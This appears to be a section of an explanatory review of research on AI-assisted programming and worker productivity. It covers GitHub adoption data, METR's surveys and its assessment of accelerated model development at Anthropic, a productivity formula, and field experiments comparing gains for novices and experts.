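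The review rate was much lower for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their work was already reviewed less than others' in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, at a rate of only about 50%. The rate then fell below 30% overall, and to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which could mean that reviewers paid less attention or that the added lines needed less discussion.

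Data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams, is less reassuring about quality than He and colleagues' revert rates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Faros tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Faros benefits commercially when managers worry about such problems, and its figures don't show that AI caused them. However, incidents reflect harm to users more directly than reverts do, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents.

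## Company records and surveys: from faster tasks to more output

A merged pull request adds to a company's output only if someone releases it and other people find it useful. Records of what developers release, and surveys about how much their work is worth, give some idea of how much the gains on single tasks increase that output.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete tools suggest code as a developer types, synchronous agents edit files while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. The study combines public GitHub activity up to March 2026 with Microsoft's internal records of who used its GitHub Copilot tools.

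The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations, as a multiple of what developers would otherwise have produced.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by 30%. Within a single generation of tools, the gains also shrink between writing code and releasing it. Synchronous agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

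To estimate what adopters would have done without adopting, Demirer and colleagues paired each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They didn't compare developers within the same year because many apparent non-adopters may use AI privately, which would make the effect look too small. Both members of a pair had to be active on the adoption date, since people tend to pick up new tools when they are busy.

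People might still adopt an agent because they expect a busy few months, so the researchers repeated the analysis with two non-AI tools, a paid GitHub plan and a file type for packaging programs, and found very small effects. Their estimate for autocomplete, 36% more commits, is also not far above the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in field experiments.

The 180% is an average of individual percentages, and less active developers in this study gained more, so it overstates the growth in total activity. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only about 11%. The release figure also covers fewer people, only 3,033 of the 41,139 Codex adopters, because the method requires developers to have released something shortly before adopting the tool. If these were the more active developers,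 their commits probably rose by less than 180%, and part of the difference between commits and releases comes from comparing different people.

Releases also vary in size, so a team that keeps to a monthly schedule could put twice as much software into each version without increasing its number of releases. The study follows developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, which may be too short for them to finish large projects.

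### Users and code quality

Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people used the extra software. They tracked new programs in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new programs had risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and more mildly on Google Play, and had hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new programs failed to reach even a modest audience.

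The additional programs may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to find users; the data can't show which. People also have limited time for new apps, so total use could stay flat even if the programs got better. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a useful program doesn't need a large audience.

Ratings and downloads are the study's only evidence on quality. Company data from the monitoring vendor Faros AI is slightly more direct. Dubach reports on his blog that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests while reviews took longer, but their DORA metrics did not change. These standard measures of software delivery include how often a team releases new versions and how often those versions cause failures. The extra merged changes therefore brought no visible improvement in delivery and no visible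 rise in failures. Faros's later data showed incidents per pull request growing, so the failure result may not have lasted.

Damage to the code itself can take longer to appear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* cites *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of Cursor in open-source projects. According to its subtitle, Cursor increases "short-term velocity and long-term complexity". Complex code is harder to change, so a team could ship more for several months and then lose some of the gain. Counts of releases in the first 30 weeks would miss most of that loss.

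### Speed and value

Surveys can cover work that leaves no public record, but the answers depend on how people interpret the question. METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers distinguishes speed from value. Speed compares how long someone's tasks take with and without AI. Value is how much more useful the person's work has become to them, their team or their managers.

Gains in speed and value can differ widely because people take on different tasks once AI makes those tasks quick. Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work without AI, and 10 hours building data dashboards with AI. If the dashboards would have taken 90 hours by hand, the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the gain in speed is 3 times. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 30 hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 60 ordinary hours, and the gain in value is 1.5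 times.

The survey found a gap of about this size. The median gain in speed was 3 times, while the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times across three differently worded questions. For one question, respondents estimated how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. On one of the three wordings, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

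The sample is weak because METR recruited largely through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if keen users were more likely to answer, the medians are too high. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking these estimates were more realistic, because its employees knew how badly developers in its first trial had misjudged their own speed, but the employees may also have overreacted to that result.

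METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This suggests people believe the tools help them a lot, but it can't show whether they are right. METR treats the figure as weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to estimate the salaries and because employees don't receive most of the value of their extra output.

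### How a coding speedup passes into output

Some of the difference between a gain on one task and a gain in total output follows from how people divide their time. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 time-horizon paper, uses a standard economic formula for this in a note from July 2026:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

*U* is the factor by which a person's total output rises, and *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. *β* is the share of time the person spent coding before AI (unrelated to the slope in METR's horizon formula). *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more code can make up for less of the other work, such as planning, running experiments and talking to colleagues. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that people divide their time as productively as possible.

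The table uses *β* = 0.5, so the person used to spend half their time coding.

| *σ* | Output when coding is four times as fast | Output if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.5 times | no limit |

With *σ* = 0, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and the 1.6 matches the earlier example of a researcher who splits the day between coding and meetings. The formula is undefined at *σ* = 1 because the exponent would involve dividing by zero, but as *σ* approaches 1, the formula approaches *U* = *g*^*β*, which here is the square root of 4, or 2.

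Demirer and colleagues use a related model, with a chain of stages from lines of code to releases, and find that their results fit a *σ* of 0.25. Their model holds the human effort at each later stage fixed, so it gives smaller gains than Kwa's. The most that unlimited output at one stage can add to the next is

maximum gain = (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *θ* is the percentage by which output at the later stage rises when output at the earlier one rises by 1%. With *θ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.25, the maximum is about 1.26 times. The second row of the table, with the same *σ* and a *β* of 0.5, allows 2.5 times, because there people can move the hours they save on coding to the work that is holding them up. An organization that leaves everyone's duties as they were could therefore lose much of the possible gain. Demirer gives managers similar advice in an article by MIT Sloan, which is to find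 out where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

### Working backwards from the amount of code

Kwa set out to estimate the gain in output at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in earlier years. At *σ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, that implies output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

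Changing *σ* hardly affects this result. If *σ* is 0.5, researchers would have shifted time away from coding, so writing eight times as much code would require a 23-fold speedup. If *σ* is 2, they would have shifted time towards coding, so a speedup of about five times would be enough. Output rises 2.75-fold when *σ* is 0.5 and 2.91-fold when it is 2.

The estimate is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote more lines of code on tasks where they could use AI, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6 (95% confidence interval). If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the gain is only 1.8 to 2.1 times in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Kwa also describes tools that METR staff have built with AI and would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. His central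 estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5 times. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The GitHub study gives another reason to distrust line counts. With *σ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, its 17.3-fold rise in lines of code would imply 4.2 times as much output, and its 2.8-fold rise in commits would imply 1.7 times as much, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Anthropic's engineers may waste less code than the average GitHub user, but an eightfold rise in lines could still accompany a modest gain in output.

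### The investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of a large gain across an organization. An AI laboratory's main output is better models, so METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The data included headcount, computing power used for training, and test results for unreleased models.

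METR measured progress with Anthropic's index of benchmarks, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

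Outsiders can't reproduce the 1.9 figure. The newsletter thezvi points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the data from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less likely.

AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The comparison is between one company and its own past, and includes no similar laboratory that worked without AI. Infobae, citing the report, also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A return to normal would then look like acceleration.

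Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions this affected. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The missing evidence may not have settled the matter anyway, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team also disagreed on some points.

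### Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain, according to The Indian Express.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey by the company provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

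Kwa's note uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt that makes the two results easier to compare. Under this rule, the pace of AI research grows with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power is the same in both cases, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above even the threefold speedup that would not surprise METR. A sixfold gain would make it 2.7 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

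Timing may explain part of the difference, because the twelvefold figure describes October 2026 and the newest internal model, which can have contributed only a little to the year's progress. Another likely reason is that employees were thinking of speed on the tasks they now do, as METR suspects of respondents to Anthropic's surveys. If 80% of the extra progress behind the 1.9 comes from AI, the same rule implies that each researcher became somewhat less than three times as productive. This result is close to Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, but both calculations rest on guessed inputs, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

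### An AI laboratory and other workplaces

Other organizations should not expect the same gain. Anthropic's staff build the tools they use, can try new models months before customers can, and know the models' weaknesses unusually well. Much of their work is writing code and running experiments, which suits agents better than work that depends on clients or regulators. METR was told that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than from agents contributing on their own, so the gains depend on having researchers who can direct and check the work.

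When Anthropic changes how it trains a model, it can also run benchmarks and see whether the scores rise. Most businesses can't test their products this way. A software company may have to wait months to find out whether customers want a new feature, and the app store data suggest that customers often don't want it.

The index covers only easily checked work, which limits what the 1.9 means. Even this evidence of real organizational output relies on benchmark tasks to measure that output.

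## Studies that compare novices with experts

The best-known studies of individual workers found that AI most helped people who were new to the job or had been doing it less well. These studies covered customer support, writing, consulting and programming. They tested tools from 2020 to 2023 that suggest text or code, and none tested an agent. Anthropic's gains, by contrast, reportedly depend on researchers who can direct and check the AI's work, which suggests that AI helps skilled people most.

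### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a chat assistant at a large software company. The data cover 5,172 support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The assistant used an early OpenAI language model to suggest replies and links to the company's documentation. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer. Workers could edit or ignore any suggestion.

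The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with colleagues who did not have it yet. They used this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *β* AIᵢₜ + *γ* *X*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of problems that worker *i* resolves per hour in month *t*, and AIᵢₜ is 1 once the worker has the assistant. The equation adjusts for busy or quiet months (*δ*ₜ), each worker's usual level (*α*ᵢ) and time in the job (*X*ᵢₜ). The remaining variation is *ε*ᵢₜ. The assistant increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 0.30 (*β*), or 15%. Without the adjustments for each worker's level and time in the job, the estimate was 24%, partly because the workers who received the assistant were already faster.

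Managers decided who got access and when, so this was not a randomized trial. The company did randomize a pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers could not identify its control group. When they compared the 22 workers who had received the assistant with other colleagues, the effect was similar.

The researchers ranked workers by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The highest fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The gain also depended on experience, separately from skill. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve.

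### Writing, consulting and programming

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, a random half received access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Professionals from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low grades on their first task improved by one to two points, while those with high grades stayed at the same level.

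In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that were over 40% higher in quality. Compared with their own earlier scores, consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and those who had started above it improved by 17%. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from chance, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

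*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The trials tested the 2022–2023 version of GitHub Copilot, which completed code as developers typed. Using it raised the number of pull requests by 26% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

That estimate is for developers who used Copilot, and 30% to 40% of those offered it never tried it. In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, developers with access submitted 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. Because few of them had started using Copilot, this implies a gain of about 22% among users, though neither figure is statistically significant. For their main estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

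Only Microsoft's trial has data on experience. Developers who had been at the company for less than the median time, which was between two and four years, gained 39%, and the others gained 13%. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). A comparison based only on who had access shows a clearly significant difference, with a 15% gain for newer developers and a 5% loss for the others. But average use in that period was so low that a 20-point difference would imply a gap of over 100 points among users, which is hard to believe. Newer developers were more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it.

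| Work | Tool | Measure | Less experienced or lower-scoring | More experienced or higher-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Suggested replies | Problems resolved per hour | +36% | No change |
| Writing | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Grade from 1 to 7 | +1 to 2 points | No change |
| Consulting | GPT-4 | Quality score | +43% | +17% |
| Programming at Microsoft | Code completion | Pull requests | +39% | +13% |

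The definition of the two groups changes from row to row. Everyone in the writing experiment was an experienced professional, so its lower-scoring group contains weak writers and people who did badly on their first task, not novices. The Microsoft comparison is between newer and longer-serving employees, and a new employee may have programmed for 20 years elsewhere. Only the customer-support study separated skill from experience, and it found that the assistant helped workers less if they had more skill or more experience.

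### Why weaker workers gained more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. Its training favoured their conversations, and after its introduction less skilled workers' messages changed more than skilled workers' messages did, and came to resemble them. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. The assistant was offering the best workers their own methods, which could also explain why they gained nothing.

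In the writing experiment, the gap between weaker and stronger writers seems to have shrunk because participants submitted ChatGPT's text, which didn't require them to learn a better way of writing. A third of participants with access submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Their editing didn't raise their grades, and unedited ChatGPT text scored as well as the work of people who had used it. If ChatGPT's answer would score 5, pasting it adds two points for someone who would have scored 3 but only saves time for someone who would have scored 5. The grades fit this explanation, since the correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

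Percentages can also exaggerate the difference between novices and experts, because the same absolute gain is a larger share of a low starting level. This can't explain the customer-support result, where the best workers' gain was zero by either measure. In the consulting experiment, the two groups' absolute gains would be equal only if the above-average group's starting scores were 2.5 times as high as the other group's, which seems unlikely for people at the same firm. The choice of measure matters more at Microsoft, where developers who had submitted few pull requests before the trial gained 33% and those who had submitted many gained 24%. If each figure is a share of the group's own output, the more productive developers probably gained more pull requests per person.

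Experts may also do harder work that depends on context the model lacks. This is a plausible explanation for the slowdown among maintainers in METR's first trial, and perhaps for the small gains of long-serving developers at Microsoft, whose jobs differ from those of recent hires. It does not explain the customer support results, because the company gave each chat to whoever was free, so skilled and unskilled workers dealt with the same mix of problems.

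A ceiling on scores may also limit experts' gains, since a writer who already gets a 6 can improve by one point at most. But problems resolved per hour has no such ceiling, and the best support workers still didn't improve on it. A ceiling also can't explain why the quality of their work fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these workers, or tempted them to accept a quick answer when they could have written a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that AI disrupted the work of top performers.

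The support assistant helped most with fairly rare problems, which workers had little practice solving. This suggests that AI makes up for a lack of experience with a particular problem, and even senior workers can lack that experience. AI also slowed the maintainers in METR's trial less on unfamiliar kinds of task, which fits this explanation. Averages for "novices" and "experts" may therefore obscure considerable variation in how much AI helps the same person on different tasks.

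### Advice that people could not judge

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also deliberately gave consultants a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. They could not easily tell that the task was beyond the model, because a model may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, and its wrong recommendations may be as well written as its right ones. The problem extends beyond consultants and GPT-4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

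The clearest case of weaker performers doing worse with AI comes from Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice. The average effect on revenue and profit was indistinguishable from zero. But the published version reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

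The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they acted on. If an adviser lists ten sensible ideas, the owner still has to work out which two suit the shop. That requires knowing the local customers, costs and competitors, and an owner who doesn't know them can spend scarce money on an idea that would work elsewhere but not in that shop.

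### Expertise in working with agents

People who use an agent face a similar problem, because they have to specify the job and judge the result. Under the break-even rule given earlier, novices have more time to save because they are slow by hand, but experts can give better instructions and check the result faster.

Suppose a task takes a newcomer 180 minutes by hand and an expert 60. These are invented figures for the same agent:

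| | Newcomer | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 180 min | 60 min |
| Chance of a usable result | 40% | 70% |
| Instructing, waiting and checking | 80 min | 20 min |
| Average time saved | −8 min | 22 min |

If the newcomer's instructions were as good as the expert's, so that both had a 70% chance of success, the newcomer would save 46 minutes and gain more than the expert. Who gains more therefore depends on how much of an agent's success comes from the person directing it. The person's direction matters much less with code completion, where a suggestion is at most a few lines long, takes seconds to read, and requires almost no instructions. Who gains more then depends mainly on how slowly the newcomer works by hand.

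The newcomer in this example can also tell when a result is unusable. A newcomer who can't will accept some faulty work and appear to have saved a lot of time until a reviewer or customer finds the fault. Time records and counts of pull requests can therefore make novices' gains from agents look larger than they are.

Records of real use give some evidence that skill helps. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to step in when something looks wrong, though their experience is with the tool and not necessarily with programming. The METR staff member with the largest estimated time savings gave agents detailed plans, but was also the heaviest user.

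However, less active developers had larger percentage gains in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues. Their low starting level may explain much of this, and a developer who rarely posts code in public may have a lot of professional experience. Checking also takes professionals time, as the recordings by Wang, Shao and colleagues showed.

None of these studies gave novices and experts the same agent for the same tasks. They make it plausible that expertise helps more with agents than it did with code completion, but they don't establish how much more, or whether the difference is large enough to reverse the earlier pattern.

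### Tool, task or outcome

The type of tool doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. The Kenyan business owners and the consultants both used GPT-4 to produce text, but lower performers did worse with it among the business owners and gained the most among the consultants. METR's maintainers mostly used an editor with a built-in agent, yet they lost the most time on the tasks they knew best, which is the same pattern as in customer support. The effect of tool type is also hard to separate from that of model date, because the studies of code completion used models from 2022 and 2023 and those of agents used later ones.

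Task messiness fits the results better. Noy and Zhang point out that their tasks needed no knowledge of a particular company and that a short prompt could fully describe each one, whereas real tasks often have vaguer aims. Participants gave ChatGPT an average usefulness rating of 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment, but in a follow-up survey two weeks later, those using it at work gave it 3.66. Of those who weren't using it, about a third said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked context. One described their writing as "unique [and] specific to [their] company products".

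Customer support is messier than writing a press release. The chats lasted 40 minutes on average, and workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong. But the assistant was trained on the company's conversations and could link to company documents, so it supplied much of the context that a new worker lacked. Workers could also see fairly soon whether a suggestion had fixed the problem. The Kenyan owners' assistant had no information about their business beyond what they told it, and the results of following its advice took time to appear and depended on many other things.

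Weaker workers therefore seem to gain when the AI has the relevant context or the task doesn't need any, and when they can soon tell that a suggestion is bad. They can lose when they have to supply the context and judge the advice themselves, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the Kenyan study. The consulting experiment shows that AI can mislead people on some tasks, but its 19-point result is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether weaker consultants were harmed more than strong ones.

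The studies also disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. In the writing experiment, weaker writers' grades improved far more than stronger writers' grades, but everyone saved about 10 minutes, so a study that measured only time would have found almost no difference between the two groups. At Alibaba, AI improved interactions with customers but did not resolve more of their problems. A grade for a document or a conversation does not measure whether the advice works in practice, while a business owner's profits also reflect what happens after the advice is given.

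None of these studies varied the tool while keeping the people and tasks the same, so the effect of agents on the gap between novices and experts is still mostly inferred. A trial that measured it directly would need to give novices and experts either code completion or an agent, on both clear and vague tasks, and have someone who knows the project review the results.

### What novices learn

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that new support workers with an AI assistant were resolving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show whether the workers with the assistant were learning the job faster or only following its suggestions.

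Software outages provided a better test, because the assistant stopped making suggestions while the chats continued. During outages, workers still did better than they had before receiving the assistant. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. This is good evidence that workers had learned something, since no one could choose when an outage happened. It is weaker evidence that following the suggestions caused the learning, because keen learners may also have paid the most attention to them.

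The design of the assistant probably helped. Workers saw each suggestion in the middle of a real problem, decided whether to use it and saw what happened next. They followed only 38% of suggestions on average, so they were still making most of the decisions. Participants in the writing experiment had much less reason to think about what they submitted, and someone who pastes in an answer gets little practice at writing one. Noy and Zhang didn't test participants afterwards without ChatGPT, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this did any harm.

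Working with an agent is closer to the writing experiment in this respect, because the agent hands over a finished change that a novice can accept without following the steps that led to it. A novice who reads the change and asks about it might learn as much as the support workers did, but the extra time would count against AI in a trial that measures speed.

The most experienced support workers at first ignored many of the assistant's suggestions but followed more of them over time, even though its advice slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Later versions of the assistant learn from those conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers write fewer replies of their own, future versions may be worse at solving new problems, and companies may have to find a way to pay skilled people for the examples they provide.
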